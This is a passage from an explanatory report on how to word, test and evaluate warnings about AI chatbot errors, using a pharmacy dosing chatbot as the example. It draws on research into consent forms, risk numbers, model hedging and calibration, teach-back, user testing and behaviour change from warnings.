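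This finding should worry anyone writing a disclosure, because the most enthusiastic users may be the least prepared to understand it. And if awe draws people to AI, rather than a belief that it is accurate, a statement about accuracy may not reduce its appeal. But the finding is a correlation, like Berkman and colleagues' results on health literacy, and it concerns willingness to use AI, which is different from using it or believing it when it is wrong. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with fewer than one in five people who had gone no further than high school. Education is not the same as AI literacy, but these figures make it hard to assume that a chatbot's users know less about AI than everyone else.

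For now, the manager has to rely on medical figures, and it isn't obvious which way to adjust them. Patients usually have a professional in front of them and a good deal at stake, so they should understand more than her customers will. But a consent form can run to many pages of unfamiliar ideas, and her notice has two sentences. A plain instruction such as "check children's doses with the pharmacist" might be understood as widely as the right to withdraw, which three quarters of trial participants understand. An error rate might be understood no more widely than randomisation, which about half understand. These are guesses, and she would do better to test the notice on her own customers.

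If she does, she also needs to question some customers who haven't seen the notice, a precaution that most studies of consent leave out. Suppose 70 of 100 customers who have read the notice know that the chatbot can get doses wrong, but so do 65 of 100 who have never seen it. Then only about five of the 100 readers learned this from the notice. People could score very well on a comprehension test of a general warning that chatbots make mistakes simply because most of them knew it already.

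## Wording the message and checking that it was understood

The pharmacy manager has decided that her chatbot's most important fault is getting one children's dose in twenty wrong. Her lawyer drafts a notice: "Responses generated by this assistant may contain inaccuracies regarding medication dosages." A pharmacist suggests "The chatbot can get doses wrong" instead. The pharmacist's version is easier to read, but it isn't clear how much that will help, and both versions leave out children, the error rate and what a parent should do.

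### What readability scores measure

Plain language is writing that readers can navigate, understand and use the first time they read it. Its writers use common words and short sentences, address the reader directly and put the main point first. Much of the work consists of small changes, such as replacing "reimbursed" with "getting paid back", as the editors did in one of the consent forms in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026).

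Many organisations check the result with a readability formula, because a computer can do it in a second. The Flesch-Kincaid formula converts a text into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The pharmacist's sentence has 6 words and 8 syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 2.5, about right for a child of seven or eight. The lawyer's has 11 words and 30 syllables. Its grade is 20.9, so a reader would need almost nine years of education after high school to understand it.

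The false statement "The chatbot can't get doses wrong" also scores 2.5, as do the same six words in random order. The formula doesn't measure meaning, layout or whether readers know the words, and it is erratic on very short texts. Replacing "ChatGPT" with "It" in "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" lowers the grade from about 9 to about 4. A terrible score is a good reason to rewrite a notice, but there is little reason to publish one just because it scores well.

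### Trials of simpler forms

Simplified consent forms have a mixed record. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 22 altered forms, most of which had simpler wording. Nine of the 22 significantly improved understanding. When the reviewers pooled 11 of the trials, the average gain was 1.73 standard deviations, enough to lift an average reader above about 96% of the people who read the ordinary form. That is hard to reconcile with the scores themselves, since understanding rose by less than ten percentage points or didn't rise at all in 16 of the 21 comparisons with published scores.

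The results are weaker still for people facing a real decision. Most of the trials asked volunteers to imagine joining a study. Seven of the altered forms went to people in real studies, and only one significantly improved understanding overall. That form was for new mothers, and the change was that they had to opt out of the study instead of opting in.

This may be less discouraging for AI than for medicine. In the pooled trials, better forms helped much more when neither group had a staff member present. Staff can probably make up for a bad form by explaining it, but chatbot users have nobody to explain a bad notice. The trials without staff may have differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

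Emanuel and colleagues tested how much to shorten a consent form. They took one from a real trial of a stroke drug and wrote two simpler versions, one of medium length and one very short. They then randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms and answer 14 questions from memory.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
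| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The short form had the best readability grade, but its readers did not score significantly better overall than readers of the long one. It had probably lost some of the details being tested, and its readers were the most likely to want more information on the study's procedures. But they did far better than readers of the long form on the most common risk. Shortening a text seems to help readers understand what remains, though they miss whatever was cut. This favours a very short notice for the pharmacy, provided it keeps the fact about children's doses. People felt about equally well informed whichever form they read (last row), which is another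 reason not to ask customers whether they feel informed.

These readers were healthy, knew the study was about understanding, and saw a timer on each page meant to make them read all of it. The manager's customers will have none of these reasons to concentrate.

It may be worth writing more simply than seems polite. In a US trial, cataract patients given a leaflet at second-grade reading level averaged 10.8 out of 12 on a test about the operation, compared with 7.7 for those who had only the usual talk with a doctor. An eighth-grade leaflet raised the average to 9.1, which was not a statistically significant gain. The trial had only 100 patients in four groups, and its methods left considerable room for bias. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) also found, in an online survey of 192 adults, that people did better with a simplified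 consent document.

Even simple English can be hard for people who know little of the language. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a simulated consent exercise in which 91 people with limited English read a form about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Of those with a bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35% of those with an English-only form. That 25-point gap is larger than most of the gains from simplifying. If many of the pharmacy's customers speak Polish at home, the manager may do better to pay a translator than to keep simplifying the English.

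Language models can now simplify text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, on subjects from law to biomedicine. Readers of the simplified versions got 3.9 percentage points more of the comprehension questions right, a real but small improvement.

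The evidence is thinner for consent forms. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, report that GPT-4 lowered the median reading grade of forms from 15 American hospitals from 13.9 to 8.9. But most of the research they review examined documents, and they found no evidence that patients understood the simplified forms better. In a Korean study of consent for liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences and improved two readability measures, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower than the originals. Koliou and colleagues suggest telling the model to keep every number, risk and alternative, and having a clinician check for omissions. The manager should do the same, because a model asked to make her notice friendlier could easily change "gets 1 in 20 children's doses wrong" to "may sometimes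 be wrong".

### Numbers that readers can use

Suppose the pharmacy also offers a symptom checker that tells some users to go to hospital at once. Of 1,000 people who use it, 50 need emergency care. The checker sends 45 of them to hospital and misses the other 5. It also sends 95 of the 950 people who don't need emergency care.

The pharmacy could advertise the checker as 90% accurate, and the claim would be true in three ways. The checker catches 90% of the emergencies (45 of 50), correctly keeps 90% of the others away from hospital (855 of 950), and gives the right advice to 90% of all users (900 of 1,000). But the figure leaves out what a user most needs to know. The checker told five people with an emergency that nothing was urgent, and only 45 of the 140 people it sent to hospital (about one in three) needed to go.

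A checker that never sent anyone to hospital would have an even higher accuracy, 95%, because it would correctly classify all 950 people without an emergency. But it would miss all 50 emergencies.

The counts in this example are natural frequencies. They start with one group of people and split it into smaller groups without converting the counts into percentages. To get from "catches 90% of emergencies" to the chance that a person it sends has an emergency, a reader needs to know how common emergencies are and combine three percentages in the right order. With natural frequencies, she only has to compare 45 with 140. In a 1998 study, the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors solved 10% of them when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies.

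Lay readers find such problems harder. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 articles in 2017, they found that natural frequencies raised the average success rate from 4% to 24%, which still left about three quarters of people with the wrong answer. A company should therefore do the calculation for its readers and print "about 1 in 3 people we send to hospital turn out to need it."

Software can also show each person only the figure that applies to her. Someone the checker has sent to hospital needs to know that 45 of the 140 people who got that advice had an emergency. Someone told to stay at home needs to know that 5 of 860 did, or about 6 in 1,000. The second figure sounds reassuring, so it should come with a list of symptoms that mean she should go to hospital anyway.

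All these figures depend on who uses the checker. If it still catches 90% of emergencies but only 10 in 1,000 users have one, it will send 9 of those 10, along with 99 others. Only about 1 in 12 of the people it sends will then need to go, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. So a company that tests its checker on hospital patients and then offers it to shoppers will publish the wrong figure.

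When a notice gives several risks, they should all have the same denominator so that readers can compare them easily. Many people see "1 in 384" as a bigger risk than "1 in 112" because 384 is the bigger number. In 1999, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked more than 600 women to compare two risks. When both risks were written as "1 in" some number, 56% of the women correctly picked the larger one, and 73% did when both were rates per 1,000. The pharmacy should therefore write that its chatbot gets about 50 in 1,000 children's doses and about 7 in 1,000 adult doses wrong, rather than 1 in 20 and 1 in 150.

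Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, put these ideas into a one-page table they called a drug facts box. It states what a drug is for and who might consider taking it. Below that, two columns show the benefits and side effects in people who took the drug and in people who took a placebo or another drug. In trials they published in 2009, some participants saw drug advertisements with the usual small print, and others saw the same advertisements with a facts box instead. In the facts-box group, 72% correctly stated how much a cholesterol-lowering statin reduced the risk of heart trouble, compared with 9% of the small-print group. Nearly two thirds of the small-print group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

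The comparison is somewhat unfair to small print in general, because drug advertisements at the time often gave no usable figure for the benefit. A table by itself may not help much. In a trial with thousands of parents that Nishimura and colleagues include, 49% understood the risks and benefits from text, 45% from a table and 67% from pictographs, which are rows of small icons with the affected ones coloured in. The box probably worked mainly because it gave people numbers they wouldn't otherwise have had.

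A box for the symptom checker might look like the one below. The second column is also invented, and the box assumes that people follow the checker's advice.

| Out of 1,000 people with symptoms | Using the checker | Deciding on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Have an emergency and go to hospital | 45 | 35 |
| Have an emergency and stay at home | 5 | 15 |
| Go to hospital without needing to | 95 | 60 |
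| Stay at home, and don't need to go | 855 | 890 |

On its own, the left-hand column makes the checker look dangerous because it misses five emergencies. Next to the right-hand column, the checker looks like a decent tool that gets 10 more people to hospital when they need it but also leads to 35 more wasted trips. Companies seldom publish a right-hand column because they would have to measure how people manage without the product, and the results may embarrass them, as they would have in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

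### What "common" and "probably" mean to readers

For years, European drug leaflets described how often side effects occur with words instead of numbers, using terms that regulators had defined. A "common" side effect affects between 1 and 10 people in 100, and a "rare" one affects between 1 and 10 in 10,000.

Patients overestimate the risk of side effects more when they read words such as "common" and "rare" than when they read figures. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry asked 120 people who were taking statins how likely two side effects were. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, while those who read the figure said 8%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, those who read "rare" said 18% and those who read the figure said 2%. Both pancreatitis estimates were far too high, but reading the word instead of the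 figure made the error about nine times as large and gave patients a worse opinion of the medicine. Leaflets now usually put a number beside the word, as in "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". That is better, though "up to" can make a side effect that affects 2 people in 100 look like one that affects 10.

Words like "probably" and "I believe" cause the same difficulty when chatbots use them. Unlike "common", which a regulator defined for drug companies, "probably" also has no set definition for chatbots, and a chatbot may not use it consistently.

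Steyvers and colleagues compared how well language models' internal confidence and people's judgments distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, which researchers can read but users normally can't see. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the three models in the study had higher internal confidence in the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached readers.

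The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' judgements were much closer to the truth.

That last result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation in which the researchers selected matching cases from ratings they had already collected. Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. The approach also didn't help people answer the questions, because most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need somewhere to check it.

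Newer models also hedge badly without instructions to do so. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models difficult factual questions and scored how sure each answer sounded. Without instructions to hedge, most models' wrong answers sounded almost as sure as their right ones. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge whenever it was unsure raised the chance that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one from 62% to 82%. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5, which went from 50% to 53%, so a company can't assume that telling a model to hedge will solve the problem.

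Even if a model hedged perfectly, readers would disagree about what its hedges meant. Tao and colleagues point out that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% sure or 70% sure. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to account for this disagreement by treating each hedge as a spread of possible readings. Their method estimates how sure an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using the model's past record of right and wrong answers. It then looks up phrases whose spread of readings fits the corrected figure, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. The method improved calibration by up to 58%, but the readings in its phrasebook come from language models, so it still needs to be tested with people.

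How people interpret expressions of certainty also varies between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o thousands of exam questions in five languages and had it say how certain it was each time. On average, 15% of its most strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The researchers then showed bilingual people the openings of answers to trivia questions, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded openings about 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

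Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. But the same bilingual people took a hedge less seriously when they read it in Japanese, which cancelled the benefit of the extra hedging. A translated "I think" therefore may not warn readers to the same degree as the original, so the manager would need to test each language version of her notice separately.

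"Overrely" in the paper's title is a strong word for these results. A person who trusted every strongly worded English answer from GPT-4o would have been right 89% of the time, which is fine for trivia questions but alarming for questions about a child's medicine. People were shown only the start of an answer, so they had nothing else to judge it by.

A reasonable compromise, based on the drug leaflets, is to put a number next to the word. A chatbot could write, "Probably. About 7 in 10 answers like this one are right." Making the number accurate would take a lot of testing. Researchers would also have to find out whether people understand it and, separately, whether such wording leads them to rely on AI more sensibly.

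### Asking people to explain it back

Some people will misunderstand even the best-worded message. The quickest way to find out is teach-back, in which people restate the message in their own words.

Suppose a pharmacist is explaining a cough syrup to a father. She begins with one or two points, for example that his daughter should have 2.5 ml three times a day, and that he should measure it with the syringe in the box instead of a kitchen spoon. She says she wants to be sure she has explained it clearly, and asks him to tell her how he will give the medicine tonight. She asks this instead of whether he understands, because most people say yes to that question. He says he will give his daughter half a teaspoon, which is the right amount, but he has missed the point about the syringe. She explains it differently, by showing him the line on the syringe, and then asks him to show her. She goes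 on to the next point only when he gets it right.

The wording of the request matters because it makes the pharmacist responsible for any misunderstanding. A father who thinks he is being tested may try to repeat her phrases, and he could recite "2.5 millilitres" correctly without knowing where that mark is on the syringe.

Teach-back has some of the best results in research on consent, though from few trials. In a review that Koliou and colleagues describe, all three spoken consent discussions that included teach-back or a test with feedback improved patients' understanding, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. Written materials improved it in only 6 of 14 trials.

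Other trials found smaller or less certain gains. In a 2010 trial by Aaron Fink and colleagues, doctors at American veterans' hospitals asked surgical patients to repeat back what they had heard. The trial had 575 patients, and the average score rose from about 68% to 71%. Nishimura and colleagues list three trials of quizzes with feedback. In one, older volunteers who took a quiz up to three times, until they got it right, scored 89% compared with 69% for the others, but some may have learned the quiz more than the study. The other two trials, with 24 and 32 patients with mental illness, showed gains of about ten points that could have been due to chance. Overall, checking and explaining again probably works better than handing over a better leaflet, but it is unclear by how much.

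A chatbot could do a simple version of teach-back without time pressure. Before giving a child's dose, it could ask the parent how she will check it, and explain again if she doesn't know. However, the same system that can get doses wrong would be judging her reply, and parents who had to do this every time would soon type whatever got them past the question. Koliou and colleagues also caution that completing a teach-back prompt doesn't establish that a patient has validly consented. It seems sensible to keep such checks for the few questions where a mistake could injure somebody. For everything else, the company can check understanding in a sample of users and use the results to improve the notice.

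### A user test for an AI notice

Since 2005, EU law has required drug companies to consult patients about the leaflet that goes in the box. Most companies do so with a user test that communication researchers in Australia developed in the 1990s. An interviewer gives the leaflet to someone who might take the drug and asks roughly a dozen questions on the points that matter most for safety. The participant has to find each answer in the leaflet and then explain it in her own words. The European Commission's guidance recommends including people who don't often work with written documents.

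To pass, 90% of participants must find each piece of information, and 90% of those must understand it. This means 81% of all participants (0.9 × 0.9), or about 16 of the usual 20, must do both. Companies test 10 people, fix any problems and then test 10 more. Each question has to pass separately, so an excellent result on how to store the tablets can't make up for a poor one on overdoses.

This is a much higher standard than most consent forms meet. None of the 13 points in Tam and colleagues' pooled figures reached 81%. The comparison favours leaflets, because their readers can look up the answer, while most consent studies test memory. But testing people with the text in front of them suits an AI notice, which can stay on the screen while the user decides what to do.

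Testing a text on 20 people can reveal serious faults but cannot prove that the text is good. If only 70% of all customers would answer a question correctly, a sample of 20 would still reach an 80% pass mark, or 16 correct answers, by luck about one time in four. A sample of 200 would almost never do so. Drug companies have to find and interview their participants one by one, but a company with a chatbot can recruit hundreds online after using interviews to find and fix the worst problems.

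Suppose the manager has put together everything so far and arrived at this notice:

> This chatbot gets about 1 in 20 children's doses wrong. Before you give a child medicine, check the dose on the packet or call our pharmacist.

She could test it as follows. The interviewer recruits 10 parents, including some who read little or speak another language at home. She hands each of them a phone with the chatbot open and asks them to find out how much syrup to give a four-year-old. She doesn't mention the notice. This is a change from the leaflet test, where participants know that the answer is somewhere on the paper, because an AI notice first has to get noticed. Afterwards, with the screen still in front of them, she asks:

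- What should you do before you give your child this dose?
- If 20 parents asked about a dose, about how many would get a wrong answer?
- The chatbot sounded very sure. Does that mean you can skip the check?

The third question goes slightly beyond the text. If many parents say yes, the notice needs another sentence.

For the second question, 16 out of 20 over two rounds is a sensible pass mark, because a parent who says "two or three" instead of "one" will probably still be careful. The first question needs a stricter mark, perhaps 18 out of 20, because a parent who gets it wrong could harm a child. She should also fail the message if even one parent misreads it dangerously, however many others pass. For example, if a parent concludes that the other 19 doses in 20 are safe to give without checking, giving the number may do more harm than good.

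If the notice passes, she tests a few hundred people online and shows the notice to only half of them, so she can subtract what people already knew.

If it fails, the interviews usually show why, and different failures need different remedies.

| What happened | What to change |
|---|---|
| Parents never noticed the notice | Show it next to the dose, not at the foot of the page |
| They saw it but missed the main point | Move that point to the front and cut the rest |
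| They misread the words or the number | Reword it, or replace the number with a picture |
| They understood it but didn't know how to check | Add the pharmacist's number or a picture of the packet |
| They still fail after three rounds of changes | Stop relying on the notice, and have a pharmacist answer these questions |

The last row is hard to follow in practice because a fourth rewrite always costs less than hiring a pharmacist. The manager should set the pass mark and the number of rounds before the first interview, before anyone has a favourite draft to defend. If a new model later cuts the error rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, she will need to test the notice again and not just change the number, because parents may see 1 in 200 as a reason not to check.

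## Testing whether informed patients act differently

Suppose the pharmacy's notice passes its test, and nearly every parent can say they should check a child's dose on the packet. The manager still doesn't know whether a father with a coughing four-year-old will check the packet at two in the morning. Researchers in medicine and public health have studied for decades whether people act on what they learn, and their answers depend a good deal on what they count as success.

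### What information does by itself

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on behaviours from vaccination to recycling. It grouped attempts to change behaviour by what they tried to alter and ranked the groups by how well they worked. Among attempts aimed at individuals, those that tried to increase knowledge worked least well, and those that tried to change habits worked best.

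Their clearest example is vaccination, where an unpublished meta-analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.04 for providing information and 0.94 for correcting misinformation. The odds of vaccination are the number of people who get the vaccine divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 50 people in 100 would get vaccinated anyway, an odds ratio of 1.04 means about 51 would after receiving the information.

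Albarracín and colleagues call every odds ratio below 1.44 "negligible." That includes an effect as small as one extra person in 100, but also an increase from 50 vaccinated people in 100 to 58, which most health ministries would be very pleased with.

The reviewers also classified each programme by what it was meant to change and did not check whether it succeeded. A lecture that nobody understood still counts as an attempt to increase knowledge. The ranking is therefore good evidence that educating people is a weak way to change what they do, but it can't show how people act once they have understood.

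People who know more tend to behave differently, which may be why education looks so promising. Financial knowledge, for instance, correlates at 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour. But the correlation falls to 0.09 when researchers measure knowledge first and behaviour later, so people may learn about money partly by managing it. The same caution applies to the link between health literacy and health.

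SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments) is a well-known American trial with disappointing results. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred not to have cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

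The researchers then tried to improve matters in a trial with 4,804 more patients. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of surviving up to six months, of the likely result of CPR, and of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with patients, families and staff to find out what the patients wanted and help everyone understand the outlook.

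Hardly anything changed. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed CPR with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate about as often and as late as before, and patients spent as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing which patients didn't want resuscitation, but the difference could have been due to chance. So it isn't clear that the information was understood, even with a nurse to explain it.

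Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, collected eleven explanations that critics had offered for the failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, and that it presented the information badly. They examined ten and judged each inadequate. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were partly defending their own trial. The eleventh explanation, which they left to a companion paper, was that the trial was wrong to try to improve dying patients' care by improving individual decisions. That seems plausible, since a hospital's routines may determine much of what happens to a very sick patient before anyone asks what the patient wants.

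*Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital* reports on a smaller Swiss trial of 115 severely ill patients, some of whom discussed their wishes with trained staff and used decision aids. Six months later, relatives or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases in this group, compared with 30% in the control group. Yet these patients were no more likely to have their wishes fulfilled, except that more of them spent their last days where they wanted to (29% against 11%). A trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. In another trial, described in *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes*, planning with a trained facilitator did lead to care that followed older patients' wishes more closely.

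People who learn that they have a genetic risk of disease can often reduce it themselves, whereas hospital patients depend on staff to carry out their wishes. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, reviewed 18 trials in which some participants were told their genetic risk. Smokers, for example, learned whether they carried a gene variant linked to lung cancer. The results seem neither to have motivated people, as some researchers had hoped, nor to have made them fatalistic, as others had feared. Smokers who received a result were no more likely to quit, and participants in other trials didn't exercise more. Diet may have improved very slightly.

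People who learned that they carried a risky variant generally behaved much like those who learned that they didn't, which suggests that the effects of good and bad news weren't cancelling each other out. However, the evidence is weak because only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation*, a second review with two additional trials, also found no benefit for diet or exercise.

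Hollands and colleagues did not review understanding as an outcome. The participants may have understood their results without changing their behavior, or they may not have understood them.

### Whose wishes count

Decision aids have a much better record. They are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for one health decision and the benefits and harms of each, and help people work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The aids covered 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or take a drug for heart disease. The comparison groups received usual care, which could include general information.

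| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

If 40 in 100 people made a choice that matched their informed values under usual care, about 70 would with a decision aid (40 × 1.75). Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, reports only moderate confidence in this result because few of the trials measured it.

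Scores for informed choice can also rise without anyone choosing differently. One well-known measure, which the psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001, counts a choice as informed only if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their own attitude, so the score can rise just because more people pass the knowledge test. People who used decision aids also had no less regret, which is slightly disappointing. Still, the aids seem to do more than teach facts, since they also made people less passive.

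These results are compatible with the failures above because the researchers were looking for different outcomes. People who run vaccination campaigns want everyone to do what experts recommend, whereas designers of decision aids want people to make the choice they would make if they understood the options, even if that means refusing.

A researcher who counts only how many patients have a test can wrongly conclude that a decision aid achieved nothing. For example, 100 men might be deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. The test can find a dangerous cancer early, but it can also lead to treatment for one that would never have caused trouble. If all the men understood this, 50 would want the test and 50 wouldn't. Without a decision aid, 50 men have the test, but only 30 of them are men who would want it. Another 30 wouldn't want the test and don't have it, so 60 men get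 what suits them. With an aid, 50 men still have the test, but 45 of them are men who want it, and 90 men get what suits them.

The effort an action takes probably also affects whether people act on what they learn. A woman who chooses an operation decides once, while someone who learns that she is at risk of diabetes has to watch what she eats every day for years. Hollands and colleagues note that earlier, non-randomised studies found more screening and preventive surgery among people with risky gene variants. But the one large trial that tested this, with people who had skipped bowel cancer screening, found no effect.

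Checking a child's dose is more like the single decision than the diet, though a parent has to do it each time. The prostate example also suggests that the pharmacy manager needs to count checks on doses separately from other checks. If her notice leads customers to check more children's doses and fewer answers about hay fever, the total number of checks may stay the same even though the notice has done what she wanted.

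### Attitudes, confidence and ease

A message can change more than what people know. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran and colleagues (2016) pooled 204 experimental tests of changing three other things: attitudes (how good or bad people think a behaviour is), norms (what they believe others do or expect), and self-efficacy (their confidence that they can do it).

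Changing people's attitudes, norms or self-efficacy changed their behaviour somewhat. Self-efficacy had the largest effect, at 0.47 standard deviations, which means that the average person whose confidence the researchers had raised did better than about 68% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.38 for attitudes and 0.36 for norms. All three affected people's intentions more than their behaviour, so a company that asks users whether they plan to check answers will probably overestimate how many will.

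Albarracín and colleagues found weaker effects for programmes aimed at attitudes and beliefs, and much of the difference is probably due to which studies each team included. Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that had changed what people thought or felt, which many ordinary campaigns fail to do. Even changing a belief isn't always enough. Albarracín and colleagues report that school programmes that convinced pupils they could improve their abilities had almost no effect on performance (0.04 standard deviations).

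Making a behaviour easier to carry out was among the most effective approaches that Albarracín and colleagues compared. The exact order of their ranking means little because it combines studies of very different behaviours, but removing obstacles worked much better than teaching people. This favours adding something like a picture of the packet to the pharmacy's notice, even though the picture teaches parents nothing new about the chatbot.

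### Acting without learning anything new

Cigarette warnings are the best test of whether people can change their behavior without understanding more. By 2016, 77 countries and jurisdictions required cigarette packs to carry pictures, such as photos of diseased lungs, but the United States did not. The D.C. Circuit, the court that decided *Canterbury*, rejected the government's proposed pictures in 2012, saying the FDA had "not provided a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking.

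In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested whether picture warnings change how people smoke. They recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in about a week's supply of cigarettes at a time, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers got the usual text warning on the side, and the others got a picture and text covering the top half of the front and back.

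Over four weeks, 40% of the smokers shown pictures tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those shown text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. The odds ratio for quit attempts was 1.29, which would count as negligible on Albarracín and colleagues' scale.

The pictures did not change smokers' perceived risk. Both groups rated the likelihood of harm from smoking at 3.4 on average on a five-point scale. But smokers with pictures felt more fear and disgust, and they thought and talked about the warning more often. Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) later analyzed the same trial in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* and concluded that the pictures worked by provoking these reactions and keeping the message vivid. None of the effect came through a change in perceived risk. Smokers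 with pictures also tried harder to avoid looking at the warnings, and those who did so were more likely to try to quit. A company that judged warnings by how much users liked looking at them would have rejected these, even though they increased quit attempts.

Pictures may interfere with learning. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, Noar, Hall and colleagues cite research in which people remembered graphic warnings less well than milder ones.

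It is less certain that pictures reduce smoking. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, followed 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, some bought cigarettes in packs with Australian warning images, such as a gangrenous foot. They thought about quitting more than smokers with ordinary packs, but they smoked about as much, a finding supported by saliva tests. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* describes a trial with 184 Marlboro smokers in which graphic and text warnings made no difference to how much people smoked.

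These two trials were too small to rule out an effect as modest as the one Brewer and colleagues found, and smokers who don't want to quit are hard to persuade. But Brewer and colleagues relied on participants' own reports, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The pictures they used were also bigger and more prominent than the text, so size may explain part of the difference. Pictures probably do prompt some smokers to try to quit, but it is unclear how many stay off cigarettes.

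Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so these findings don't show that warnings work on people who understand nothing about the risks. Brewer and colleagues didn't test whether smokers could explain the labels, but the Marlboro smokers answered about six of eight questions about the risks correctly just before the trial began. A frightening picture reminds smokers of a danger they already know about, and the right response, to stop smoking, is obvious and the same for everyone.

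An AI warning has neither advantage. A red symbol beside a child's dose might well prompt more parents to check it, including some who couldn't say why it was there. But the symbol can't remind a parent that chatbots invent doses if she never knew they did. And if it appeared beside every answer, people would spend time checking answers that were right, whereas hardly any smoker is worse off for trying to quit.

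### Disclosures that backfire

A disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. The main evidence concerns conflicts of interest, such as a doctor recommending a drug made by a company that pays her.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied this with jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and some of their estimators were told this in large bold type under the suggestion, while the rest were not told.

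Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for the advisers. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested $24.16, so disclosure made the advice worse. Cain and colleagues also found that estimators generally didn't discount the advice enough.

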